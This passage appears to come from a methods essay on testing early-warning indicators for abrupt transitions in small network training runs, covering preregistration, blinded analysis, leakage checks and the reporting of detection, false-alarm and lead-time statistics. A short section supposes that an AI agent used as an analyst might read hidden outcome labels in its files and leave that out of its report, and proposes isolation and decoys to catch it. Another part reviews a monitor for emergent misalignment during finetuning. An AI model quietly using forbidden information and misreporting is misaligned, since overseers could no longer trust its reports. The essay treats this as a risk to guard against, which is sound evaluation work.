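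A threshold can also be too easy to meet. For two of the frozen tests, Howe predicted a range of steps for each transition and expected about 90% of transitions to fall inside it. The threshold for the first test was 7 out of 10, which a method that was right only 60% of the time would meet in 38% of tests. The results, 10 and 9 out of 10, are more informative than the fact that the rule passed.

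A badly chosen measure is harder to repair. Howe registered rank correlation to compare the previous-token rule with the training-loss rule. The two rules tied on this measure, although the previous-token rule gave far more warning, and Howe concluded that the measure was wrong as designed. The paper reports the failed comparison and adds the lead times. Because the registered measure is on record, readers can see that the more favourable comparison was added later.

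A failure criterion states what result would make the researcher give up the claim. Howe claimed that previous-token heads form before copying ability in public models, and pre-registered that one model family with the opposite order would refute the claim. None of the three families showed the opposite order. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) applied a stricter rule, under which an idea had to show an effect of at least three standard deviations or be shelved. Its overall result was negative. Without a failure criterion, a researcher can describe a weak result as promising and try another version.

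### Howe's registrations and the question of who keeps the record

Howe kept the registrations as dated commits (saved versions of files) in a public code repository. Howe committed the plan and failure criteria before the code, and the specification of the 45 induction runs before those runs started. Each of the frozen tests was also recorded before its runs began.

The paper also has a table of 11 failures, four of which met a registered criterion for abandoning a claim. The table includes the 50% rule, the faulty comparison measure and the promising spectral indicator that turned out to detect interventions. It also includes a prediction about Pythia that underestimated both how much warning the previous-token score would give and how well the training loss would do. Readers need to know how many attempts lie behind the successes to judge how impressive they are, and such a list provides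 that information.

Howe's abstract says that every prediction was timestamped before its data existed, but the 466 grokking runs predated the study. For those runs, the commits can show only that Howe fixed the rules before scoring the test portion. Howe also acknowledges that no third party holds the registrations. The dates in a repository normally come from the author's own computer, and an author can rewrite the history before anyone else has a copy. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) reports a similar weakness. Readers can use its plan's digital fingerprint to check that a copy is unchanged, but the date depends on the researchers' private repository.

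Registries such as OSF Registries and AsPredicted solve the dating problem by supplying the date, but they can't show that the researcher hadn't already done the training runs. This is a real possibility with small networks, since one of Li and Sreedhar's runs takes about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. In Vaccaro's template, researchers declare that data collection has not begun and describe their pilot tests, but this still relies on their honesty.

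Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, registered their analysis on AsPredicted and committed to running it on the first eligible language model released afterwards. Of the seven combinations of prompts and settings that had produced a false result on the previous model, six did not do so on the new one. For training runs, a researcher could take the test seeds from a public random number drawn after the registration date, such as a lottery result, so that nobody could pick seeds for the results they gave.

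### Exploration on separate runs

Preregistration is still uncommon in machine learning. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI conferences and journals do not require it and argues that they should, but acknowledges that it can make projects longer and more stressful. A more basic objection is that a fixed plan might discourage unplanned exploration, which often leads to important findings. Vaccaro also discusses the view that preregistering makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds.

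Vaccaro answers that experiments that take little compute need registration more, because researchers can more easily search for a version that works. Researchers can still explore as long as they label the results as exploratory. With small networks, they can fully separate exploration from testing by forming a hypothesis from one set of runs and testing it on another.

Howe's work on the gap between alarm and transition is an example. A registered study showed that the gap was not a fixed number of steps, because it more than doubled when the learning rate or the batch size was halved. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the transition. Howe labelled this pattern exploratory because it came from data already seen, then registered a range for it and trained five new runs. All five fell within the range.

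*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) applies this separation in a two-part form. Researchers first record the question, data and success measure in part one. They then develop their model freely and record the details of the finished model in part two before they open the test data.

The reply is weaker for large models, because a second run may be too expensive. Registration also has a drawback if the researcher later thinks of a better analysis. The researcher can still report that analysis alongside the planned one, but it must be tested on new runs before it counts as equally strong evidence.

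### A template registration

The example below is for an induction study with 20 positive runs and 18 controls. The researcher registers everything except the threshold before training, and adds the threshold after calibration but before training the test runs. A worthless indicator that was equally likely to raise an early alarm in positive and control runs would meet the example's success criterion less than once in 4,000 tests.

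| Decision | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The previous-token score gives at least 500 steps' warning of induction and stays quiet in runs where induction cannot form. |
| Event | An advantage of at least 2 nats on repeated text at two evaluations in a row, 50 steps apart. The transition is the first of the two. Losing the ability later does not cancel it. |
| Alarm rule | The score exceeds the threshold at two readings in a row, and the alarm falls at the second. Only the first alarm in a run counts. |
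| Threshold | The lowest value that gives no alarm in the calibration controls. |
| Preprocessing | A trailing average of three readings and no other processing. |
| Calibration runs | 8 positive runs and 8 controls. |
| Test runs | 12 positive runs and 10 controls, with seeds from a public random number drawn after registration. Controls run for 20,000 steps. No new runs after scoring. |
| Exclusions | Only crashed runs, each replaced by the next seed. A positive run without an early alarm is a miss. A blocked run that transitions leaves the control group, and the paper reports it. |
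| Comparisons | An alarm at a fixed step, a training-loss threshold and a lower threshold on the copying measure, all set on the calibration runs. |
| Success bar | At least 10 of 12 transitions detected 500 or more steps ahead, at most 1 alarm in the 10 controls, and a longer median lead than every comparison with no more false alarms. |
| Failure criterion | Fewer than 7 of 12 transitions detected that early, or alarms in 4 or more controls. Anything between failure and success is inconclusive. |
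| Pilot history | Every indicator, threshold and training recipe tried so far, including abandoned ones. |
| Changes | Dated amendments before scoring. Any later analysis carries the label "exploratory". |
| Record | A third-party registry, with a digital fingerprint of the analysis code. |

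## Keeping the analyst from knowing which runs transition

A registration can't settle every question in advance. Someone still has to decide whether a strange log came from a faulty run, or whether a run that hovered around the criterion transitioned. Researchers who know which answer would help their indicator may lean towards it without noticing.

### Two meanings of "blind"

Howe calls three of the induction tests blind, meaning that Howe fixed every constant, then trained fresh runs and scored them once. One test used a wider network and less repetitive text, the second used a new artificial language, and the third used a new learning rate. Fixing the constants first rules out tuning them to the test runs, but Howe's definition still allows the scorer to know which runs are blocked.

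In most other fields, blinding means hiding the outcome, or the group a case belongs to, from the person who judges the data. The two practices prevent different errors.

| Error | Frozen rule, fresh runs | Hidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning the threshold to the test runs | Prevented | Prevented |
| Designing the indicator on runs that later test it | Prevented | Not prevented |
| Excluding a run because it spoils the result | Not prevented | Prevented |
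| Relabelling a borderline run | Not prevented | Prevented |
| Using controls with a different recipe | Not prevented | Not prevented |

### Evidence from medicine and biology

The clearest evidence on blinding comes from clinical trials in which two assessors judged the same patients, but only one knew which treatment each patient had received. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, analysed 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. On average, the assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%).

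A small number of judgements produced this bias. The two assessors agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, and reclassifying about 3% of patients would have removed the bias. Assessors who knew the treatment recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treated groups, where they probably hoped for success.

Comparisons between different trials often find no bias from lack of blinding. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, studied 142 meta-analyses and found no average difference between trials with and without blinding. They suggest that blinding may matter less than people believe, or that other differences between the trials may have obscured its effect, but they still recommend it as a safeguard. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation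 of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and also found no effect of unblinded assessors, even for subjective outcomes.

The paired assessments deserve more weight because they compare judgements of the same patients. The kind of outcome probably matters too. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found a negligible effect for objective and subjective outcomes pooled together, but a clear one in studies of subjective outcomes alone. The size of the bias is less certain. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled three studies of paired assessments and found an exaggeration of 14%.

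Experiments on ants offer a close parallel to control runs. Ants usually attack strangers but not nestmates, so researchers use pairs of nestmates as controls. van Wilgenburg and Elgar (2013), in *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, found that 11 of 15 blind experiments reported aggression between nestmates, compared with 9 of 42 non-blind experiments. The measured difference between strangers and nestmates was also twice as large in the non-blind experiments. The experiments used different species and methods, so blinding may not explain the whole gap. But observers who expect little aggression between nestmates could easily overlook a brief bite, just as an analyst might dismiss a brief alarm in a blocked run as noise.

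Van Wilgenburg and Elgar also describe an older experiment that assigned flatworms to student observers at random. Students who expected active worms counted 49 turns on average, while students who expected sluggish ones counted 10. The students had little training, so the gap would probably be smaller among experienced observers.

*Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) matched 83 blind experiments in evolutionary biology with similar ones that were not blind. The unblinded experiment had the larger effect in 63% of pairs, and unblinded effects were about 27% larger on average. In a broader search of published papers, those without blinding had a higher proportion of significant results, but their exact p-values did not differ detectably from those in papers with blinding.

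### How physicists hide the answer

Particle physicists mostly analyse numbers with software, so their work is closer to the analysis of training logs. In *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman explain how bias can still enter through the cutoffs, called cuts, that physicists choose for selecting events. Often a range of cutoffs would work equally well, but each gives a slightly different result.

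Suppose there are 2,500 background events in the region where a signal might appear, and a physicist applies ten cuts that should each keep 90% of the remaining events. If the physicist chooses cuts that each keep 1% more events than expected, the excess compounds to about 10%, which looks like a signal of roughly three standard deviations. Klein and Roodman note that a bias this large would take some effort or some early luck, but each cut would look reasonable by itself.

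Physicists can also bias a result if they stop looking for errors once it agrees with the accepted value. Four measurements of the speed of light between 1930 and 1940 were all about 17 km/s too low, and a later study suggested this bias as the reason. The evidence is circumstantial, since a flaw shared by the techniques would also make the results agree. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* (Roodman, 2003) gives another example, a set of particle-lifetime measurements that agreed more closely than would be expected by chance, with a probability of only 1.5%.

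Physicists have several ways to hide a result while they work on it:

- When Frank Dunnington measured a property of the electron in the early 1930s, the result depended on an angle in the apparatus. Dunnington asked the machinist to make it close to 340° but not exactly 340°, and measured it only when the analysis was complete.
- The KTeV experiment's software added a secret constant to the result and could also reverse its sign. The physicists could see that a change in the analysis moved the result, but not in which direction.
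- In searches for rare events, physicists hide the region where a signal would appear until they have fixed the cuts and estimated the background.
- The gravitational-wave experiment LIGO sometimes inserted fake signals into its data. According to Edge's *Blind Analysis*, the analysts went as far as preparing a publication before they learned whether a signal was real.

The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the cosmologist Saul Perlmutter have argued for using blinding methods in other sciences. Stanford News (2015) lists their options as adding noise, adding a bias or scrambling the labels. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) acknowledge that it can be hard to hide the result while keeping the features an analyst needs. This is a serious problem with training logs, because the shape of a curve may be both the evidence for an alarm and a clue to the outcome.

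### Whether an automatic alarm needs blinding

Scoring with a fully automatic alarm rule needs no blinding, since a program with a fixed threshold gives the same alarms whoever runs it. Blinding still matters before and after scoring, because people choose what goes into the program and what happens to its output.

*Systematic Review*, a survey of 121 publications on brain imaging in rodents, found none that mentioned randomised, blinded data analysis. Many made the same argument, that their analysis was free from bias because it was fixed or needed little human input. The reviewers still rated the risk of bias as high in every publication.

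**Choosing features.** If a researcher chose the layer or the smoothing window while looking at the outcomes, the rule is still biased when it runs automatically. The bias from several small choices can add up, as it did with the ten cuts.

**Excluding runs.** BenZvi's *Physics 403* describes an experiment that reported a split peak in a particle's spectrum. Follow-up data did not show the split. The investigators had checked the instrument whenever the split was missing, found something wrong each time and discarded those data. They did not make the same checks when the split appeared.

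The same thing could happen with training runs. Suppose an indicator detects 21 of 30 transitions, and one run in three has an oddity in its log that could justify excluding it. A researcher who inspects only the nine misses will drop about three of them, raising the detection rate from 70% to 78%. A researcher who inspects all 30 will also drop about seven of the detections, and the rate will stay at about 70%.

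**Labelling borderline transitions.** Suppose two of ten controls raise an alarm, one more than the success bar in the template registration allows. One of these two runs met the 2-nat criterion at a single evaluation, and the next evaluation is missing from the log. If the researcher decides that this run transitioned, one alarm remains among nine controls. The false-alarm rate falls from 20% to 11%, and the indicator passes that part of the test.

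The person who labels transitions should therefore see the behavioural measurements but not the indicator. Hróbjartsson and colleagues took a similar precaution in their review by blanking out the comparisons between assessors in copies of the trial reports before team members rated each trial's weaknesses.

### A masking procedure for training runs

Most of the physicists' methods hide a single number, and Klein and Roodman note that the methods they describe don't work when people inspect events one by one. An analyst who judges individual training logs therefore needs a procedure closer to the one used in clinical trials.

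1. Give one person the key and another the analysis. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* makes the same division between a data manager and an analyst. The key holder gives each run a random code and keeps the only list that connects codes to runs. A researcher working alone can have a script do this and encrypt the list, but that offers weaker protection.

2. Ask a third person to label the transitions from the behavioural measurements alone. This person settles all borderline cases before anyone computes an alarm.

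3. Remove run names, seeds, dates and hyperparameters from the logs. Put the logs in one format with readings at the same steps, and include only the indicator under test.

4. Cut the logs so that their length reveals nothing about the outcome, as described below.

5. Mix in extra controls and surrogates, and don't tell the analyst how many. An analyst who knew that 12 of 22 records were positive could simply raise alarms on the 12 highest scores. For an indicator that rises steadily, reserve control runs are better than surrogates, which would be easy to recognise. The key holder reports alarms on surrogates separately from alarms on real controls.

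6. Release each record in blocks of, say, 500 steps. After each block, the analyst records whether to raise an alarm and how likely a transition seems, as a percentage. The analyst can't revise an earlier entry after seeing a later block. The confidence levels make it possible to draw an ROC curve afterwards.

7. Collect all exclusions, with reasons, before opening the key. The key holder then opens it once. At the BABAR particle experiment, as Roodman describes, colleagues reviewed an analysis and requested changes while the result was still hidden.

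The cuts in step 4 have to end positive logs before the transition, or the analyst will see it. If controls run to the end of their budget, the analyst can identify them by their length.

The key holder could cut each positive run at a random point between 500 and 700 steps before its transition. For each control, the key holder could then pick a positive run at random and draw a new cut point from that run's range. Run lengths would then follow the same distribution in both groups. Reusing a positive run's exact cut point would help the analyst identify positive runs, because any run with a unique length would have to be positive.

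If the rule is fixed and automatic, the program replaces the analyst in step 6, but separate labelling and masked exclusions are still necessary. The published paper should state who knew what at each stage. *Reporting animal research*, a guideline for animal experiments, recommends reporting this separately for allocation, conduct of the experiment, outcome assessment and data analysis.

Blinding can delay the discovery of something unexpected. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist who was looking for a rare particle decay. An earlier experiment had put the decay's rate at no more than about one in a million, so the physicist concentrated on reducing background. The true rate was around one in 10,000, and the physicist could have seen the signal on the first day. Klein and Roodman recommend a method that leaves part of the data open to full exploration. In a training study, the pilot and calibration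 runs can serve this purpose.

### Checking for leaks

Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, seemed to add numbers, giving the answers by pawing the ground. He still answered correctly more often than not when his trainer left the room. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst arranged a trial in which nobody present knew both numbers, and Hans failed. The horse had been responding to unconscious signals from anyone who knew the answer, so removing the trainer had not been enough.

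Masked training logs can also contain several clues at once.

| Leak | How it reveals the group | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| File size | Controls often train for longer, and one-layer models have smaller checkpoints | Supply only the shortened logs, padded to equal size |
| Checkpoint count | Positive runs may stop soon after the transition | Supply no checkpoints |
| Loss level | Removing repetition or a layer changes the loss a network can reach | Omit the loss unless it is the indicator |
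| Weight norm (the overall size of the weights) | It reflects weight decay, which may differ between groups | Omit it, or match the training settings |
| Dates and file order | All the controls may come from one later batch | Reset dates and shuffle the files |
| Last readings | They may show the ability already forming | Move the cut earlier |

A plot of the indicator can reveal to the analyst which runs transition. At BABAR, the physicists had hidden the numerical result, but a plot of the data would still have shown its rough size and sign. So they altered the plotted variable, and they could not draw the fitted curve over the data because its shape would have revealed the result.

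Before the analysis, the key holder can ask a colleague to sort the records using only file details and the first few readings. If nothing leaks, the colleague should do no better than chance. With 12 positive runs and 10 controls, however, the AUC for an uninformative clue varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.13, so this check will find strong leaks but can miss weaker ones.

An indicator can reveal which runs transition even when every label has been removed. This is true of any indicator that depends on weight size when weight size alone separates the transitioning runs from the controls, as it did in one of the pools that Wang and colleagues studied. Blinding removes only the analyst's bias, so the only remedy is to use more closely matched controls.

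### AI agents as analysts

An AI agent can read the outcomes directly if they are in the files it receives. A configuration file may name the recipe, a commit message may mention which runs failed, and the scoring code may contain the list of positive runs. The agent could come across any of these while exploring the folder for ordinary reasons, and it might not mention this in its final report. Leaving the files out is therefore stronger protection than telling the agent not to look.

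The agent should work in an isolated folder that holds only the masked records, with no network access and no memory of earlier sessions. The key holder should keep a complete log of the agent's commands. A decoy file with randomly assigned outcomes provides another check. If the agent's alarms match the decoy much better than chance, the file influenced its judgement.

Public checkpoints present a different problem because the agent may have learned the outcome from published papers. For example, Howe reports that all five Pythia suites examined developed copying ability at about 2.1 billion tokens. An agent that recognised a Pythia curve could use this fact even if the file had a random name. Fresh runs avoid this problem because no paper can have reported their outcomes.

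## Reporting detection, false alarms and lead time together

After the key holder opens the key, the tester reduces a list of alarms, outcomes and dates to a few numbers. The same indicator can look nearly perfect or nearly useless depending on which numbers the tester chooses. The grokking test by Wang and colleagues shows this because they published several summaries of the same 17 runs.

### Several summaries of 17 runs

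Wang and colleagues fit a linear model to the network's confidence in the right answers and use the model's residual, or misfit, as their indicator. Every two steps, they record the log-probability of the right answer to each of 100 fixed training examples and reduce the 100 values to 19 quantiles. They fit the model to these quantiles in each window of 500 steps. The alarm fires when the residual exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two windows in a row.

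The held-out test had five runs that grokked and 12 controls that had not grokked by step 6,000. The AUC was 0.93, which means that the run that grokked had the higher score in 56 of the 60 possible pairings with a control. The alarm results look much weaker than the AUC.

| Alarm rule | Transitions detected | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual above 5 times baseline once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
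| Above 10 times baseline in two windows in a row (selected) | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| Above 20 times baseline once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not given |

Under the selected rule, four alarms were correct and six were false, a precision of 40%. That figure depends heavily on the mix of runs, 29% of which grokked. If only one run in 20 grokked, 1,000 runs would produce 40 correct alarms and 475 false ones, a precision of about 8%. The strictest rule detects half as many transitions and raises half as many false alarms, so its precision would also be about 8%.

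The AUC of 0.93 can't describe these alarms. As a threshold loosens, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate can only rise. The detection rate is therefore at most 0.40 up to a false-alarm rate of 0.25, at most 0.80 up to a false-alarm rate of 0.50, and at most 1 beyond that. The largest possible area under a curve through the three points is

0.25 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.80

Joining the points with straight lines gives about 0.66. (The selected rule requires persistence and the other two don't, so it may not belong on the same curve. Leaving it out raises the limit to 0.85, which is still below 0.93.)

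The likely explanation is that the AUC and the alarm table measure different things. Wang and colleagues describe the AUC as a ranking of whole runs, whereas the table counts a detection only if the alarm came before grokking. They continued training for 1,000 steps after a run reached 99% test accuracy, so a late jump in the residual could raise a run's rank without giving warning. In one of the five grokking runs, the alarm came late. The scoring method also makes a large difference. When they ranked 22 related runs by each run's highest residual, the AUC was 0.41, slightly worse than chance.

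Anyone who publishes an AUC should state how they scored each run. To support an early-warning claim, the scores should use only readings from before the transition, and the control runs should be shortened to match. Boettiger and colleagues consider the AUC a useful overall measure but point out that the full ROC curve gives more information about the trade-offs between detection and false alarms. Someone who can tolerate few false alarms needs to know the detection rate at the far left of the curve, but the AUC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates.

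### Other seeds and other explanations

Wang and colleagues applied the selected rule to another 16 runs with different seeds. Five of them grokked, and the rule detected none of the five. It also raised no false alarms. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference from the first group, because ten alarms placed at random among all 33 runs would all land in that group only about once in 4,800 tries. The two groups probably differ in some way, perhaps in the baselines that the rule multiplies by ten. Wang and colleagues report the failure and don't treat the second group as support for their threshold. Across both groups, the rule detected 4 of the 10 runs that grokked and raised false alarms in 6 of the 23 that didn't.

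Weight decay probably differed between the positive runs and the controls, so it offers a simpler way to tell the 17 runs apart. If all five positive runs had a value of 1 and no control did, a rule that raised an alarm at step 0 whenever weight decay was 1 would have detected all five transitions with no false alarms. The average warning would have been about 3,400 steps, the full wait before grokking. On the other 16 runs, the counts suggest that one run with a weaker setting grokked, so the rule would have detected four of five transitions, also with no false alarms. The residual does worse than the weight-decay setting on every measure, and the setting is known before training starts.

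The detection rate also depends on which runs are excluded. Wang and colleagues left out runs with a weight decay of 2, probably four in the main test, which generalised so early that they did not count as grokking. The detection rate over every run that generalised would be 4 of 9 (44%) if the rule missed all four, and 8 of 9 (89%) if it caught them all.

### How much warning the alarms gave

The median lead of 1,068 steps is about 31% of the average wait, and its 95% interval runs from 142 to 2,426 steps. Wang and colleagues computed the interval by bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed leads and recalculates the median each time. With only four leads, the usual bootstrap interval runs from the shortest lead to the longest. That range contains the true median only 87.5% of the time, rather than the labelled 95%, because all four leads fall on the same side of the true median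 with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. With six leads, the range would contain the true median 97% of the time.

The median covers only the successful alarms. When Wang and colleagues included the late alarm, the median lead fell to 574 steps and the interval began at −226 steps. Leaving out failures can also make a worse rule look better. An otherwise identical rule that missed the run with 142 steps of warning would have a longer median lead. Howe avoids this by giving late alarms a lead of zero and counting absent alarms as misses.

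Lead time should start at the end of the window that triggers the alarm, because nobody can raise the alarm before then. Dating alarms to the middle of a 500-step window would add 250 steps to each lead, which is more than the shortest lead in this test.

### Ranking skill without warning

Rank correlation gives little information about warning time. In Howe's 30 induction runs, the previous-token and training-loss rules tied at a rank correlation of 0.977, but their median leads were 975 and 50 steps, respectively. Rank correlation uses only the order of the alarms, so it would equal 1 whether every alarm came exactly 975 steps before its transition, 50 steps before, or 50 steps after.

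The range of lead times confirms the difference between the two rules. The previous-token rule gave between 825 and 1,125 steps of warning in every run, while at least one of the loss rule's alarms came 25 steps after the transition.

If a report gives only the share of transitions that forecast intervals contain, a late forecast can also look as useful as an early one. Howe used 15 of the runs to measure the errors of a forecast that the transition would come 975 steps after the alarm, and from those errors set an interval that should contain 90% of transitions. The interval was 300 steps wide, while the earliest and latest transitions were 1,750 steps apart, and it contained all 15 transitions in the remaining runs. An interval built in the same way from the loss rule also contained the transitions, but it became available only about 50 steps before them.

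An early signal can also indicate that a transition is coming without helping to predict when. In the same runs, a graded measure of copying behaviour rose before the transition, but its rank correlation with the transition step was −0.03.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* has an even larger gap between how well its monitor ranks checkpoints and how early it warns. The monitor separated dangerous checkpoints from safe ones with an AUC of 0.989 over 468 checkpoints. Among the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The median lead time was zero. The study's summary counts alarms "at or before" the crossing, which gives 20 of 24. Counting only alarms before the crossing gives a detection rate of 4 of 24, or 17%. The monitor can still save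 money by showing which checkpoints deserve a full behavioural test, and the study recommends it mainly for that purpose.

Scoring alarms against a fixed horizon, which also helps with censored runs, measures timing and detection together. Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross (2018), in *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks*, did this with measles records from 60 British cities. They estimated how fast infections were growing from the last few readings and raised an alarm when growth passed a threshold. An alarm was correct only if infections reached a tenth of the largest outbreak within the next five readings, or two and a half months. They drew a second ROC curve for a horizon of five months. Both curves were better than chance but far from perfect. Estimates from too few readings were noisy and caused false alarms, while estimates from too many were dominated by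 the decline after the previous outbreak and gave few correct predictions.

For training runs, a minimum lead is usually more useful than a maximum. A tester can require alarms to come at least L steps before the transition to count as detections, then report the detection rate for several values of L. Howe's previous-token rule detects 30 of 30 transitions for any L up to 825, while the loss rule detects only about half at L = 50. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the rate drops from four of five to three of five once L exceeds 142.

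### What a clean set of controls can show

The exact 95% interval is 28% to 99.5% for a detection rate of 4 in 5, and 21% to 79% for a false-alarm rate of 6 in 12. At a base rate of one in 20, precision is about 20% if both rates are at the best ends of their intervals and about 2% if both are at the worst.

A result of zero false alarms needs an interval just as much. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of no alarms in n independent controls is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper limit:

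p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger n, this limit is close to 3/n. The table also gives the limit for one alarm, to show how much a single alarm raises it.

| Controls | Upper limit with no alarms | Upper limit with one alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 15 | 18% | 28% |
| 33 | 8.7% | 14% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| 93 | 3.2% | 5.0% |

Showing that a false-alarm rate is below 5% therefore takes at least 59 control runs with no alarms. At 20,000 steps per run, that is 1.18 million steps, about twice the whole budget in the earlier example of choosing a control set. Most small studies can't run that many controls, but they can report the upper limit on the false-alarm rate that their controls support.

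Howe describes false-alarm rates as "certified" after zero alarms in 10 controls, and later in 33. The word is too strong for either result, because neither shows that the rate is within the 5% cap set by the study's protocol. A rule with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would produce no alarms in ten controls 11% of the time. With 33 controls, the 95% upper confidence limit is 8.7%, which is still above the cap. Only ten of the 33 were trap controls, the kind most likely to cause a false alarm, and the limit for those alone is 26%.

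The type of control matters as well as the number. Howe had also called the previous-token rule certified, based on ten clean controls in the plain language, before it failed on all ten trap controls. The 26% upper limit on its false-alarm rate was correct for controls like the first ten, but trap controls were a different population. A safer wording for the combined rule would be "no alarms in 33 controls, ten of them trap controls, with upper limits of 8.7% overall and 26% for traps".

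### Readings from the same run

Counting checkpoints instead of runs seems to solve the shortage of data, since ten runs with 500 readings each supply 5,000 readings. But neighbouring readings in a run resemble one another, and all of them share a seed and a recipe. If any two readings from the same run have a correlation of ρ, then n readings in groups of m are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

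independent readings. With ρ = 0.5, the 5,000 readings are worth about 20.

The fine-tuning study shows the size of this effect in real data. One version of its monitor flagged 53 of 251 safe checkpoints, or 21%. If the checkpoints were independent, the 95% interval would be about 16% to 27%. The study, which had 36 runs, instead resampled whole runs to keep each run's checkpoints together, and got an interval of 8% to 39%. About 26 independent checkpoints would give an interval that wide.

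The best version of the monitor flagged only 2% of safe checkpoints. It raised no false alarms in the 12 benign runs, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 22% per run.

### Several indicators at once

A laboratory may watch many indicators at once because it is worried about several abilities or doesn't know which indicator to trust. Suppose it watches 20, each with a false-alarm rate of 5% per run. If their alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a control run is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real indicators are seldom independent, and the combined rate could be anywhere from 5%, if all 20 fire in the same runs, to 100%, if no two ever fire in the same run.

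With 20 independent indicators, keeping the combined false-alarm rate at 5% requires a rate of about 0.26% for each. Showing that one indicator meets this standard would take over 1,100 control runs without a false alarm. Treating the whole set as a single alarm rule, such as "any of the 20 fires", and measuring its false-alarm rate directly takes far fewer runs and doesn't require assuming independence. Requiring two indicators to agree also helps. If the indicators are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, this lowers the combined rate from 64% to 26%.

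Trying many indicators and reporting the best is a different problem, because the best score is partly luck. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, studied small image networks that learned to represent certain features of their images, then abruptly lost part of what they had learned. Kakati combined 11 signals with three standard methods for detecting change, making 33 pairings. The best pairings raised an alarm within ten epochs of the decline in only 9 of 26 cases, and they also raised alarms in some runs without a decline. Even 9 of 26 is probably optimistic, because these pairings were picked after the results were known.

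More indicators would not necessarily have helped, because indicators that share a blind spot can all be wrong together. After the declines began, 8 of the 11 signals gave better readings for the declining runs than for the stable ones at every checkpoint, so a vote among the signals would have favoured the declining runs.

In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, Clements and Ozgul (2016) kept populations of a single-celled predator in tubes and cut the food supply in some of them. They analysed 16 populations that passed a tipping point and ten controls that had constant food. They tried all 127 possible combinations of seven indicators, including body size. If every combination were worthless and had a 30% chance of a false alarm in each control, each would have a 2.8% chance of producing no false alarms in all ten, and on average three or four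 of the 127 would produce none. A report should therefore give the number of indicators and rules tried.

### Choosing the threshold by cost

No threshold is best for everyone, because the right one depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let F be the cost of responding to a false alarm, and M the extra loss from a transition that nobody was warned about. If the probability of a transition is p, raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and staying silent has an expected cost of pM. An alarm is the cheaper choice when

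p > F / (F + M)

If missing a transition is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, an alarm is justified whenever the probability of a transition exceeds 1%. If the two errors are equally bad, the probability has to exceed 50%.

At a base rate of 5%, an alarm from Wang and colleagues' selected rule raises the probability of grokking to 7.8%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 2.1%. The alarm can change a decision only if F/(F + M) lies between these two values, which means that a miss is between about 12 and 48 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is less than about 12 times as bad, it is better to ignore the alarms, and if it is more than about 48 times as bad, it is better to respond in every run.

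The table applies the same calculation to the three published rules. It gives the average cost per run at a base rate of one in 20, counting each false alarm as a cost of 1. The rates come from only 17 runs, so the figures illustrate the method and are not a recommendation.

| Policy | A miss costs 10 | A miss costs 20 | A miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never respond | 0.50 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 20 times baseline | 0.54 | 0.84 | 3.24 |
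| Selected rule | 0.58 | 0.68 | 1.48 |
| 5 times baseline | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Respond in every run | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Ecologists have used this reasoning to defend sensitive alarms. Boettiger and colleagues argue that many false positives may be acceptable if missing an avoidable collapse would do more harm. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* criticises the usual language of hypothesis testing on the same grounds. Scientists conventionally limit false positives first, often to 5%, and only then ask how many real effects the test will find. For early warnings, this order implies that missing a catastrophe is better than raising a false alarm.

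The case against sensitive alarms is that people may stop responding to them. The formula assumes that people respond to every alarm. At a precision of 8%, there are about 12 false alarms for every correct one. If staff come to investigate only one alarm in four, a rule that detects 80% of transitions will lead to action in only 20% of them. A stricter rule that detects 40% would do better if people still acted on all its alarms. How quickly people stop responding depends on who they are and how much work each check takes, and tests on small networks can't measure it.

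Responding to an alarm can also do harm. When Wang and colleagues halved the learning rate whenever their alarm fired, one run in ten failed to grok, whereas none failed when they halved it at a fixed or random step. The one failure in ten could be due to chance, but there was no reliable gain to offset it. Any such harm should be included in F.

Both arguments can be right if different alarms lead to different responses. An extra behavioural test is cheap, so F is small and a low threshold makes sense. Stopping a large training run is expensive, which justifies a higher threshold. If testers report the rates at both thresholds, readers can choose the one that fits their response.

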